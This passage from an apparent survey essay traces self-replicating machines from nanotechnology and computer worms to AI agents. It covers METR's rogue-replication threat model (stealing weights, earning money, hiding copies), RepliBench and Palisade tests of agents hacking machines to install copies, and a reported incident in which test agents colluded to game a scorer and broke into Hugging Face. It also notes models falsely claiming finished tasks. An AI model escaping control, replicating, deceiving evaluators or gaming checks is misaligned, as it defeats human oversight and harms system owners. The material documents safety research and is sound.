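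In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" that a molecular factory could fit on a desk, with its machines bolted in place and its materials delivered from outside. It could make the parts of another factory, but none of its own parts could survive in the wild. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, summed up the paper by saying that "non-self-replicating systems provide a simpler and more efficient way" to manufacture with molecules. He complained that fear of runaway machines had distracted people from more serious matters, including strategic competition.

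Drexler and Phoenix argue that grey goo is unlikely to arise by accident, because nobody trying to design a good factory will stumble on a machine that can forage, digest almost any living thing and copy itself outdoors. Freitas agrees that such machines are highly unlikely to arise solely by accident. Neither argument rules out somebody building them on purpose, but defenders of containment can fairly reply that the dangerous part is then the human mind planning the attack.

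### Worms that outran their opponents

A computer worm is a program that spreads from one computer to another without anyone's help. It makes none of its own hardware or electricity, so its closure is close to zero. This doesn't make it easy to contain, for a reason the NASA team had already illustrated with an imaginary robot that reproduces by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. Such a robot can't reproduce in a desert, but it multiplies rapidly in a warehouse full of robots without fuses. The internet similarly provides worms with working computers to copy themselves onto, and people keep adding more.

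The Slammer worm appeared on 25 January 2003 and attacked computers running certain Microsoft database software. According to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by David Moore, Vern Paxson and colleagues, the number of infected machines doubled about every eight and a half seconds at first. The worm infected at least 75,000 machines in all, and reached more than nine in ten of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. At the original rate this would have taken two and a half minutes, but the worm, like Freitas's replicators, was limited by its own waste, because it produced so much traffic that it clogged the connections it needed.

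Slammer had no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic alone put cash machines out of service and led airlines to cancel flights. Network operators then blocked the traffic, and administrators restarted their machines and installed a patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier.

The Slammer outbreak supports both sides of the argument. People understood the worm within hours and ended the emergency, and the worm did nothing in response. But nobody could have devised a useful defense in the first ten minutes. The planning that could have prevented the outbreak had already been done, and too few people had acted on it. If Slammer had carried instructions to erase data, understanding it within hours would have helped little.

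Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, lasted much longer. It infected millions of Windows computers, although Microsoft had again released a patch beforehand. Security companies, researchers and internet authorities formed a working group that cut most of the infected machines off from the worm's controllers. The controllers responded with new versions, so there were minds on both sides. The feared attack never came, but hundreds of thousands of computers were still infected more than ten years later.

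Conficker survives because hardly anyone has a reason to remove the last of it. Many of the infected machines are old, and their owners either don't know about the infection or can't easily update them. The working group contained Conficker by making it fairly harmless, but did not get rid of it. That kind of containment is enough for most purposes, but it would not be enough for a replicator that could do serious harm starting from a few survivors.

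In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a public library of code that programmers borrow from one another, and stole passwords and access keys. GitHub, the company that runs the library, removed more than 500 infected packages. In November, a revised version left stolen data in more than 25,000 public collections of code. People had again made the revisions, as defenders of containment would expect. But the worm could spread without deceiving each new victim, because programmers had already set up their computers to fetch one another's code automatically.

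None of these worms came close to dominating anything. They depended on machines that people owned and could turn off, which is the best evidence that such replicators can be contained. But the worms kept spreading even when people had the means to stop them, because those people were numerous, busy and badly coordinated. A replicator may therefore not need to be smarter than people if it can spread faster than they fix their machines.

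### Mirror bacteria

Living things are harder to contain than computer worms because they can make nearly all of themselves from what they find around them. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and all known organisms use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned against making one in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science*.

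They feared that immune systems, which recognise ordinary bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to control it. The organism could then cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with little to stop it.

People had expected a mirror organism to starve outside a laboratory, because most natural food has the wrong handedness for it. The scientists concluded that some nutrients have no handedness and that a mirror bacterium might find enough of these to live. Other replicators that seem to depend on something only people can supply might also be able to survive without it.

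The danger is still uncertain, because nobody can test it without making a mirror organism. Some scientists think the warning is too speculative and worry that restrictions will spread to harmless work on mirror molecules, which might lead to longer-lasting drugs. The scientists who gave the warning don't want to stop that work. They ask only that nobody create a whole mirror cell unless convincing evidence shows it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for one.

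They also estimated that making a mirror bacterium would take at least another ten years. Scientists discussed the matter further at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. As of 2026, no laboratory is known to have made a mirror bacterium, and agreement among the scientists and funders involved is still the main restraint on the field.

A mirror bacterium would have no mind, which makes it a serious counterexample to the claim that the danger lies only in intelligence. If the warning is right, people could understand such an organism perfectly and still have no way to remove it from the soil and the sea. Defenders of containment can answer that people noticed the danger years before anyone could make one. A mindless replicator can't prevent its own cancellation, so people who foresee the danger have a very good chance of stopping it while it is only a proposal, though they lose much of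 that advantage once the first copy gets out.

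## Would machines that copy themselves evolve?

People who contain a replicator by cutting off its supplies are assuming it will still be the same machine after a million copies. If copying errors can change what it needs or how it behaves, people may have to keep finding new weaknesses. Lem's flies on Regis III arose through such changes. Moore wanted his artificial plants to copy one blueprint exactly so that they wouldn't change in this way. Scientists have disagreed since the early 1980s about whether a careful designer could prevent such changes over billions of copies.

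### Sagan and Newman against Tipler

The disagreement began in 1980, when the physicist Frank Tipler argued that we are probably alone in the galaxy, because another civilisation's self-copying probes would have reached us by now.

Some readers thought that the probes would destroy one another first. In Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a March 1982 collection of letters, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj pointed out that each probe would need some way of recognising its own kind. Sooner or later, they wrote, that mechanism would fail in one probe, which would start breaking up the others for parts because they are a richer source than bare rock. They added that perfect self-repair would take an infinite amount of energy.

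The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman made the best-known reply in 1983. They argued that no wise civilisation would build such probes, because a mutation might lead the machines to wipe out their makers or ignore every limit on their own numbers. In the worst case, the machines would turn all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. Sagan and Newman assumed a much higher rate of copying than Tipler had, according to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012).

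Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, recounts that Tipler conceded the danger of mutation in his original paper but argued that engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight. They could build in restrictions so basic that any altered probe would never work. Wiley suggests that a checksum, a short number calculated from the machine's whole description, might be enough. A new machine would recalculate it before starting up and stay switched off if the result didn't match.

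Wiley also compares the probes with the human body, whose cells divide about 10,000 trillion times in a lifetime. Even with that many divisions, many people never get cancer. Exploring the galaxy would take only about 100 billion copies, one for each star, which is 100,000 times fewer. He infers that the risk of a cancerous probe appearing anywhere in the galaxy is about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer.

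The comparison understates the risk from the probes. Human cells have inherited defences against cancer that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while the probes would have a new and largely untested design. A runaway probe could also go on multiplying after everything around it was dead, whereas a tumour dies with its host. Still, Wiley's margin is so wide that even if copying a probe were a thousand times as likely to go wrong as dividing a cell, the risk for the whole galaxy would be only a hundredth of one person's risk of cancer.

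He also argues that an advanced civilisation's probes would be at least as intelligent as people and would notice when one of their offspring was dangerously abnormal. That could be true, but it doesn't help a designer of mindless machines, who has to rely on something like the checksum.

### How many copies would differ

Suppose that the description of a machine is *L* bits long and that each bit has a probability *u* of being wrong in the copy. The chance that every bit is right is (1 − *u*) multiplied by itself *L* times, which is very close to e<sup>−*uL*</sup> when *u* is small. For a description of 10 billion bits, or 1.25 gigabytes, this gives:

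| Error rate per bit | Share of copies that differ from their parent | Altered copies in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | about 1% | about 10 million |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | about 0.001% | about 10,000 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | about 0.00000001% | about 0.1 |

At the highest of these error rates, changes also build up from one generation to the next. Moore's yearly doubling produces a billion machines in thirty years, and around 14 per cent of them would differ from the first machine if altered machines copy as well as the rest. At the lowest rate, probably none of the billion would be altered.

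A designer could get from the first row of the table to the last by having the machine carry three copies of its description and, wherever they disagree, go with the majority. A bit then comes out wrong only if it is wrong in at least two of the three copies, which happens with a probability of about 3*u*². If *u* is 10⁻¹², that is 3 × 10⁻²⁴, well below the bottom row. The Nadjs were right that nobody can make copying perfect, but a designer doesn't need perfection, and this improvement requires only some extra memory and checking.

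The calculation assumes that errors occur independently. A burst of radiation could damage all three descriptions at once, and a fault in the part that compares them could let any number of errors through. The second failure is more worrying, because a machine that can't check its copies may have descendants that can't either. A designer can make this less likely by having the parent and the offspring each run the check, so that errors get through only if both checks fail.

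Not every fault is heritable, though. If von Neumann's constructor fits a part badly, the new machine may work poorly, but its description is still correct, so its own offspring should be sound. Selection can build on a change only if the machine passes it on, which usually means the change is in the description.

### Why most errors just break the machine

Most of the ten million altered machines would be no threat. Some errors fall in parts of the description that do nothing. Most of the others do damage, because a working machine needs thousands of details to be right together, and far more changes would spoil that arrangement than improve it. A random change to a drawing of a gearbox is much more likely to produce a jammed gearbox than a faster one.

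Coreworld was a simulation from around 1990 in which short programs ran side by side in the same memory. When researchers added a fairly complicated program that could copy itself, its copying introduced errors that eventually drove it to extinction.

To start evolution, an altered machine has to get past the checks, still be able to copy itself, and leave more descendants than the original. If one altered machine in a million met all three conditions, there would be about ten of them in the top row of the table and practically none in the bottom row. Ten could be enough, because a single variant among 100 million ordinary machines, leaving 1 per cent more copies in each generation, would outnumber them after about 1,850 generations, and Lem gave his machines millions of years.

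Designers should most fear errors that remove a restriction. *Prospect of von Neumann probes and the implications for the Sagan-Tipler debate* describes Alex Ellery's biologically inspired limit for space probes as a version of the Hayflick limit, the cap on how many times most human cells can divide. A probe limited to 40 rounds of doubling could have about a trillion descendants, enough for every star in the galaxy, before the line ended. The limit is a sensible precaution against ordinary growth, but a probe whose counter broke would keep multiplying after all the others had stopped, so even a very rare failure would matter. Cancer cells get round the Hayflick limit in much the same way.

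None of these safeguards works on a machine that changes its design deliberately. The factories in Dick's "Second Variety" improve their claws without any copying errors, and Dneprov's crabs vary because their inventor meant them to. A checksum confirms only that a copy matches its parent's plan, so it won't detect that the parent has changed the plan. Deliberate redesign doesn't require much intelligence. A machine could change one measurement at random, build the result, and keep the new version if it worked better. Anyone who wants replicators that adapt to unfamiliar surroundings will be tempted to allow this, which would introduce the variation that Tipler's engineers worked to prevent.

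### What copying programs have done

No one has built a physical machine that could test these arguments, but researchers have studied self-copying programs for more than thirty years. The most famous example is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray created at the start of the 1990s. He wrote one self-copying program, 80 instructions long, and ran it in a simulated computer where its descendants competed for memory and processing time. Ray designed the system to introduce mutations.

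Parasites soon appeared, shorter programs that had lost the instructions for copying and used a neighbour's instead, so they reproduced faster. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) adds that Ray's programs developed forms of symbiosis. Nobody designed the parasites, and they succeeded by becoming simpler, as Lem's flies did. But Ray had supplied the mutations and chosen a language that tolerated them. Tierra therefore shows what selection can do with heritable errors, but not whether an engineer could prevent them.

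In a later system, Avida, programs could earn extra processing time by doing small calculations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) describes how Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, tried to prevent mutations that made the programs copy faster. He tested each mutant by itself and removed any that copied faster than its parent. The programs still got faster, because mutants had appeared that responded to the test conditions by not copying, then copied quickly once they were back among the others. None of them understood that there was a test. Ofria's removals left only the fast copiers that he couldn't detect.

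This makes an evolving replicator harder to contain by inspecting it. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a newer experiment. Programs got more chances to interact if they could work out a mathematical formula, but those chances were reduced if they took many steps to do it. Programs evolved that ran one set of instructions when the system was testing them and another when they met a neighbour. In this case the difference was harmless and saved computation.

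Tierra and Avida each began with a hand-written program that copied itself. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, began with random bytes instead. They filled a "soup" with about 131,000 programs, each 64 bytes long, in a language in which only 10 of the 256 byte values are instructions. In each round the computer joined programs in pairs, ran each pair as a single program that could overwrite itself, and split the two apart again. Programs were not rewarded for copying or for anything else. Even so, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in about 40 per cent of the runs.

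The team thought that the programs' changes to one another were mainly responsible, since takeovers were about as common with no random mutation at all. Two years later, some of the same researchers corrected this. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, had a way of recognising a copier as soon as it appeared, without waiting for it to take over. They ran each program next to random partners and followed the results for five generations. They then counted how many programs they had to test, on average, before they found a copier:

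| How the programs arose | Programs tested per copier found |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Completely random bytes | 29 million |
| Random bytes from a mixture rich in useful ones | 94,000 |

Random sampling from a good mixture thus found copiers about fifty times as fast as the soup did. Interaction let the copiers spread. When Knierim and colleagues restricted how programs could combine copied pieces, copiers still appeared but didn't take over.

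One in every 29 million random strings can copy itself. The language makes this easy because it has an instruction that copies a byte, and the computer provides unlimited energy and another string to overwrite. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried SUBLEQ, a language in which their shortest copier was 60 bytes long, no copiers appeared in billions of runs, but one that they wrote and added to the soup spread quickly. So a factory whose description runs to billions of bits will not assemble itself by chance, and somebody will have to build the first one. Lem allowed for this by having visitors bring automata to Regis III.

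Cicala and colleagues went on to study how copying evolves after it first appears. Their programs were 32 bytes long and used the instructions of the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. The first copiers moved themselves two bytes at a time and needed the whole program to do it. Later ones used a single instruction that copies a block of memory, which took up a few bytes and left the rest free for mathematics. The later type also survived mutations better, and it replaced the earlier type even when the programs had no formula to solve. When the researchers removed that instruction, programs evolved a more complicated loop that did the same job, though much more slowly.

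So selection can make copying more robust without help from an engineer. It can also work around a missing part, so leaving a part out of a replicator may not contain it. But populations that faced only one difficult formula kept failing, even when the researchers rewarded partial progress. Populations solved the hard formulas reliably only when programs could occasionally move in from groups working on easier ones.

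### If some probes ate the others

The Nadjs' cannibal probes would somewhat resemble Ray's parasites. The astrobiologists Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that such predators might explain why we see no probes. Unlike the machines in the berserker hypothesis, these would hunt other machines rather than living things. Wiley doubts that they could catch enough probes, because the original probes would be heading outwards at full speed and a predator would also have to stop and copy itself.

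Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested the idea with equations that biologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. Leaving out travel between stars, they are:

d*R*/d*t* = *b*<sub>R</sub>*R*(1 − *R*/*K*) − *d*<sub>R</sub>*RP*

d*P*/d*t* = *b*<sub>P</sub>*RP* − *d*<sub>P</sub>*P*

*R* is the number of ordinary probes around a star and *P* is the number of predators, both in thousands. Ordinary probes multiply at the rate *b*<sub>R</sub> until they approach *K*, the most the star can support, and predators eat them at a rate set by *d*<sub>R</sub>. Predators multiply at a rate set by *b*<sub>P</sub> when they find prey, and otherwise die off at the rate *d*<sub>P</sub>.

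According to the second equation, the two populations stop changing when *R* = *d*<sub>P</sub>/*b*<sub>P</sub>. Forgan mostly set *d*<sub>P</sub> and *b*<sub>P</sub> to 1 and *K* to 20, so a star that could support 20,000 ordinary probes ends up with about 1,000 of them and some 430 predators. The predators keep their prey 95 per cent below the number the star could support, but more than a thousand machines remain around every star.

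Forgan ran the full model on a network of 500 stars and varied how fast the probes multiplied, how many each star could support and how readily they moved on. The populations sometimes rose and fell over millions of years, but large numbers of ordinary probes survived every time. He concluded that predators don't explain the silence. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) criticizes some of his assumptions but reaches the same conclusion.

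Forgan included predators from the start, so his model doesn't show whether copying errors would ever produce one. It does suggest that people shouldn't count on runaway machines to destroy each other. Dick's factories nearly did, but they were fighting over the last of the tungsten, whereas Forgan's probes never run out of raw materials.

### Hendrycks on selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applies the same reasoning to AI systems that companies already sell. He argues that these systems meet the conditions for natural selection, because companies adapt them to different purposes, copy the designs that do well and drop the others. The systems don't have to copy themselves for this to work, which makes the argument a modern version of Butler's.

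Second, Hendrycks argues that this process will favour selfish systems, meaning those that expand their own influence at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. He imagines one company telling its AI never to break the law and another telling its AI not to get caught. The second system has more options, so it will usually do better, and competitors will feel pressure to copy it. Systems that are hard to switch off will also tend to stay in use. Hendrycks thinks that even if some developers build unselfish systems, less scrupulous developers will outcompete them. Because software can go through many generations in an hour, this could happen much faster than evolution in animals.

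*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI system as selfish if it helps people to build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. This broad definition makes it easier to show that selection favours selfishness but harder to show that the result would be a disaster, because it also covers convenient products that nobody fully understands and many ordinary machines.

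The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich raise a more basic objection in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but compare it with the breeding of domestic animals. People choose which systems to keep, and they can choose docile ones, as they did with dogs. Fierce competition between companies doesn't change this if customers want obedient products. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AI systems very dangerous if the systems went feral and reproduced without supervision.

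Domestication better describes how people develop AI now, but it protects them only from traits they can see. A breeder can tell which dog bites, but a company choosing between two AI systems may know only which one made more money. The Avida programs passed their test by behaving differently during it than they did outside it. Hendrycks partly anticipates this problem, since he expects the most successful systems to deceive their overseers.

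### What would settle it

Engineers could partly answer this question for physical replicators before building one. They could simulate a design in detail, damage its description in millions of ways, and measure what fraction of the damaged versions still pass the checks and reproduce. Cicala and colleagues did this on a small scale when they changed one, four or eight bytes in their copying programs. Multiplying the fraction that do by the expected number of altered copies would estimate how often copying errors would produce variants that selection could act on.

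Even if a test of a billion copies produced no viable variant, the true rate could easily be as high as three in a billion. At that rate, a fleet of 100 billion probes would produce about 300 viable variants. Testing could justify confidence in a few thousand closely watched machines on the Moon much more easily than in a fleet that nobody would ever see again.

A useful experiment would be to run the same competition between AI systems twice. In one run, people would choose which systems to copy by their results alone. In the other, they would also inspect how the systems got those results. If deception increased over many generations in both runs, Hendrycks's case would be much stronger. If inspection kept deception low even when it improved a system's results, Boudry and Friederich would have good evidence for domestication, at least for as long as people control the copying.

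## AI systems that copy themselves: how far the stories' conditions are met

People still control nearly all the copying of AI systems. An AI model is essentially a huge file of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds to what it reads. To make a second copy, a company puts the same file on another computer and starts it. An agent, a model set up to act on a computer as well as write text, could in principle copy itself the same way. Autonomous replication means that an AI system, without human help, obtains computing resources, runs copies of itself on them and keeps those copies running.

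An AI system that copies itself has an easier task than von Neumann's machine, which had to build its offspring from loose parts. People have already built the computers it needs, so in this respect it is closer to a computer worm than to one of Dick's factories. Copying the model's file is simple, and a checksum confirms that the copy is exact. The harder steps are getting hold of the file, finding a computer powerful enough to run it, and keeping control of that computer.

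### METR's threat model

METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, described how this might happen in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about, which people use to decide what to measure and guard against. METR's account runs roughly as follows:

1. A capable model gets out of its developer's control, because somebody steals the weights, the developer publishes them, or the model copies them out itself.
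2. Agents running the model start to act with nobody in charge of them. A person may have set them going on purpose, or they may have slipped away from their operator.
3. The agents get money, honestly or otherwise, and spend it on computing power.
4. They use the computing power to run more copies, which bring in more money.
5. The copies spread out and hide, so that the authorities can't shut them all down.
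6. Once there are enough of them, they do serious harm, for instance through cyberattacks.

METR looked for a decisive barrier to AI agents copying themselves and didn't find one. Criminals already make billions of dollars from fraudulent emails to businesses, and METR estimated that agents with 5 per cent of that trade would earn hundreds of millions a year. An agent can't legally sign a contract for a room full of computers, but METR doubted that this would stop a competent agent. After talking to experts, it concluded that agents could probably hide most of their computers if they used known methods well.

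None of these steps requires superintelligence, and a capable criminal gang could do most of them. METR's agents would rely on ordinary cunning and the ability to replace their losses, which makes them closer to Saberhagen's berserkers than to the machines of Dick or Lem.

METR was much less sure how much harm would follow. Anyone who obtains the same weights can use them directly for fraud or cyberattacks, so the uncontrolled copies would increase the harm only if they did more than criminals and hostile governments were already doing with the model. They might keep going longer than people would, since they can't be arrested and don't retire. But they would start with a tiny share of the world's computing power, and people would have better-equipped AI systems to use against them.

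### When the copies would multiply

Suppose a copy earns $1 an hour after paying for its computer, and a new copy costs $500 to set up. The first copy can pay for another in 500 hours, or about three weeks. The population grows only if copies run for longer than that, on average, before people shut them down.

More generally, a copy that clears *p* dollars an hour and lasts *L* hours earns *pL* dollars in its lifetime. If a new copy costs *C* dollars, those earnings pay for *pL* ÷ *C* new copies, and the population grows when that number is more than one. The table starts with 1,000 copies that pool their earnings and buy new copies as soon as they can afford them:

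| Average time before somebody shuts a copy down | Copies left after 90 days |
|---|---|
| 250 hours | about 13 |
| 500 hours | 1,000 |
| 1,000 hours | about 8,700 |
| Nobody shuts any down | about 75,000 |

People can stop the copies from multiplying without finding every one, as long as they find the average copy before it has paid for its replacement. In this example, cutting the average time to find a copy from 1,000 hours to 500 stops the growth, and halving it again nearly wipes the copies out.

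That dollar an hour is also hard to earn. A copy that does honest work competes with agents that companies run openly, often on better hardware. Competition tends to push the price of such work down towards the cost of the computing, which would leave nothing to spend on new copies. Crime may pay better because honest competitors stay out of it. But a thousand copies running the same fraud would soon make victims scarcer, just as Freitas's replicators would run short of sulphur.

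An agent that steals computing power pays no rent, so time limits its spread more than money does. If a copy needs *H* hours to take over another machine and start a new copy there, the average copy has to last longer than *H* hours before the machine's owner removes it for their number to grow.

### RepliBench

In April 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, a set of tests for the skills an AI system would need to copy itself. *RepliBench* divides autonomous replication into four abilities: getting the model's weights, starting copies on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping the new computers while avoiding human control. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. In one task, an agent has to set up a copy of a model on another machine in a network, and the copy then has to do the same. In others, the agent signs up for a simulated cloud computing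 account or tries to pass an identity check of the kind banks use.

The best model had a more than 50 per cent chance of solving tasks in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 of the 20 when AISI used the hardest versions. AISI counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. This is a lenient standard, because a model that succeeds on only 7 per cent of attempts has a 52 per cent chance of meeting it.

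The models did well on tasks with a clear interface, such as choosing and renting a computer of the right size. They failed the identity check completely, and struggled to set up copies that would keep running and to take weights from a realistically defended system. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who built the tests, concluded that the models did not then pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

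Some failures may have had little to do with ability. AISI saw models claim to have finished a task without doing anything, skip steps that seemed ethically dubious, and refuse to continue after noticing they were in a simulation. A model that refuses in a test might not refuse in other circumstances, so the scores could understate its abilities.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracked 11 of the 20 families over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. AISI still thought models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because the tasks are simplified and a real replicator would have to do several things in sequence undetected. If there were four stages and an agent got through each 60 per cent of the time, it would get through all four in about 13 per cent of its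 attempts (0.6⁴). It could try again after a failure, but outside a test a failure may also give it away.

AISI had found no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and many other experts published in February, judged that existing systems could not yet escape human control, but that some of the relevant skills were improving. It also said that experts disagreed widely about how likely an escape was.

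AISI meant RepliBench mainly to provide reassurance. If a model can't do all the tasks, it probably can't replicate, at least by the route they describe. That reasoning is weaker if there is an easier route. A worm can spread without a bank account or an identity card, and in 2026 researchers began to test agents that spread as worms do.

### Breaking in and starting a copy

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested agents on the whole process of self-replication. They set up computers with known kinds of security flaw and told each agent to break into one, install a model there with the software it needs to act as an agent, and start it. The new agent could then attack another machine.

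| Agent | Whose weights it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | A Qwen model's | 6% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | A Qwen model's | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | A Qwen model's | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | A Qwen model's | 81% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Its own | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | Its own | 33% |

Parameters are the individual numbers in the weights, so the 27-billion-parameter model is the smaller of the two. Anyone can download Qwen's weights because the developer publishes them.

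Opus 4.6's 81 per cent success rate attracted the most attention, but Opus was installing Qwen rather than copying itself. If the new agent is the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen, it will succeed in only about 33 per cent of its own attempts. This is the decline that von Neumann had to rule out, in which each machine makes something simpler than itself. Here the decline stops after one generation, because Qwen can install Qwen. The 33 per cent rate is therefore a better guide to whether such a chain could continue, although it comes from a much less impressive model.

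According to The Decoder, an agent running the smaller Qwen model went from a computer in the United States to others in Canada, Finland and India and left a working copy in each country. Each hop took about 50 minutes. If every copy made another every 50 minutes without limit, one copy would have more than 250 million descendants within a day. The supply of suitable computers would limit this growth, since each must have a security flaw that the agent can find and a powerful processor.

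Palisade's computers had both. The website Live in the Future points out that a competent administrator would have repaired the flaws, that the researchers explicitly told the agents to replicate, and that nobody reviewed the agents' commands before they ran. But the agents had to find the flaws themselves. In *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts who spoke to Live Science were more worried about criminals using agents to automate familiar kinds of attack than about AI getting out of control on its own.

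In August 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, discussed research on self-sustaining AI worms in his newsletter, Import AI (2026). He put the success rate of a full attack at about 37 per cent and expected the internet to become a "complex ecology" of attacking and defending agents. Some agents might find a niche living off other people's infrastructure, and people might have to release their own agents to act like white blood cells. His forecast is closer to Regis III than anything else in the research. But the defending agents could go wrong too, which is the drawback Bill Joy saw in a shield of nanomachines.

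*Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026) describes a narrower test. Researchers asked models to write a program with which a language model could replicate. The program passed only if it produced a working grandchild, which rules out copies that run but can't reproduce. Five flagship models and two published models of about 30 billion parameters succeeded. None of the eighteen models that the researchers ran on their own computers did, though the largest of these also had 30 billion parameters. The only refusal came when a content filter blocked the same request to Claude Opus 5.5, which had already shown that it could write such a program. Replication also requires somewhere for the copies to run.

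### Fifteen television boxes

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published tests of whether a replicator could run on cheap household devices instead of in data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes the tests in detail.

Anthropic's team first tested whether a small model could get itself running on unfamiliar equipment. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, set up the necessary software on eight of nine kinds of hardware. The team then split Gemma 4, a 26-billion-parameter model, across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each and together produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of a word, so the boxes would need nearly six minutes to write a hundred words.

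In another experiment, an agent had to spread through eight simulated devices that the team had deliberately left open. GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other published model that the team tested could do this without GLM-5.2's help. But GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout, because its file of more than a terabyte was too large for the devices. It installed a far smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device it reached.

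The tests produced no replicator, because the model that could spread was too big to run on the devices and the models small enough to run there couldn't complete the whole process. Anthropic expects this gap to close. It projected that models of up to 30 billion parameters would be capable enough by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* repeats this condition, which headlines about the report tended to omit. The projection is based on a general index of AI ability, and a model can improve at mathematics and coding without becoming reliable at a long job on a slow machine.

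Anthropic also estimated that setting up a new copy at the speed of the television boxes would take 28 to 51 hours for the 9-billion-parameter model and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma. By the growth condition, a copy of Gemma would have to go undisturbed for at least three days on average, and perhaps more than six, for the number of copies to grow. Many owners of cheap television boxes would leave a copy alone for years, but network companies could easily spot files of several gigabytes moving from house to house.

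Kimwolf, a network of devices that criminals had hijacked, had more than two million devices at its peak. At 15 devices per copy, a network that size could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma. Tom's Hardware calculates that one agent would need some 6,300 years to infect that many devices, even at 28 hours each, but new copies would share the work. One copy would become about 131,000 after 17 doublings, which would take between seven weeks and three and a half months at 71 to 150 hours per doubling. This estimate assumes that Gemma could do the whole job, which it can't yet, and that no one cleans the devices in the meantime.

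The 133,000 copies would still have little computing power between them. Anthropic estimated it as equal to about 40 H100 data-centre chips, which would fill five ordinary AI servers. An attacker could get that much computing power far more easily, so the copies would be dangerous mainly because they would be hard to remove.

Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* quotes Anthropic's warning that a self-replicating AI would have "no centralized point to shut off", even if it took days to double. *Az Anthropic szerint hónapokra lehetünk attól, hogy az AI önállóan terjedjen* (2026), from the Hungarian news site 444, describes a worst case in which several such systems would gather into swarms and attack computer hardware. Anthropic's researchers want people to make devices harder to break into and to prepare for a world in which they can't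 get rid of the replicators.

Outside experts disagreed about how much of this to believe. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who found the paper interesting but detected "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that AI might hijack the entire internet within a year. Television boxes with the combined computing power of forty chips are far short of that. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more troubled, because a worm that can improvise might get into devices its makers never planned for. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario was worth considering but not a prediction, since nobody knows how likely it is.

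Li's point is the strongest reason to take the research seriously. Slammer could attack only one kind of software, and a single patch stopped it. A worm that can read an error message and try something else would not depend on one flaw, so one patch wouldn't stop it.

### The Hugging Face attack

The most serious incident so far involved many agents but apparently no replication. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on 8 July to see how well they could exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone. By mistake, some tasks had no solution, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat.

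The agents found a place to leave one another messages. More than 50 were using it within a few hours, and by 13 July about 1,200 had posted over 70,000 messages and files. Most were looking for a general way to get the automatic scorer to pass them. About 700 later attacked Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. They understood that this was outside their assignment but thought it would help the group.

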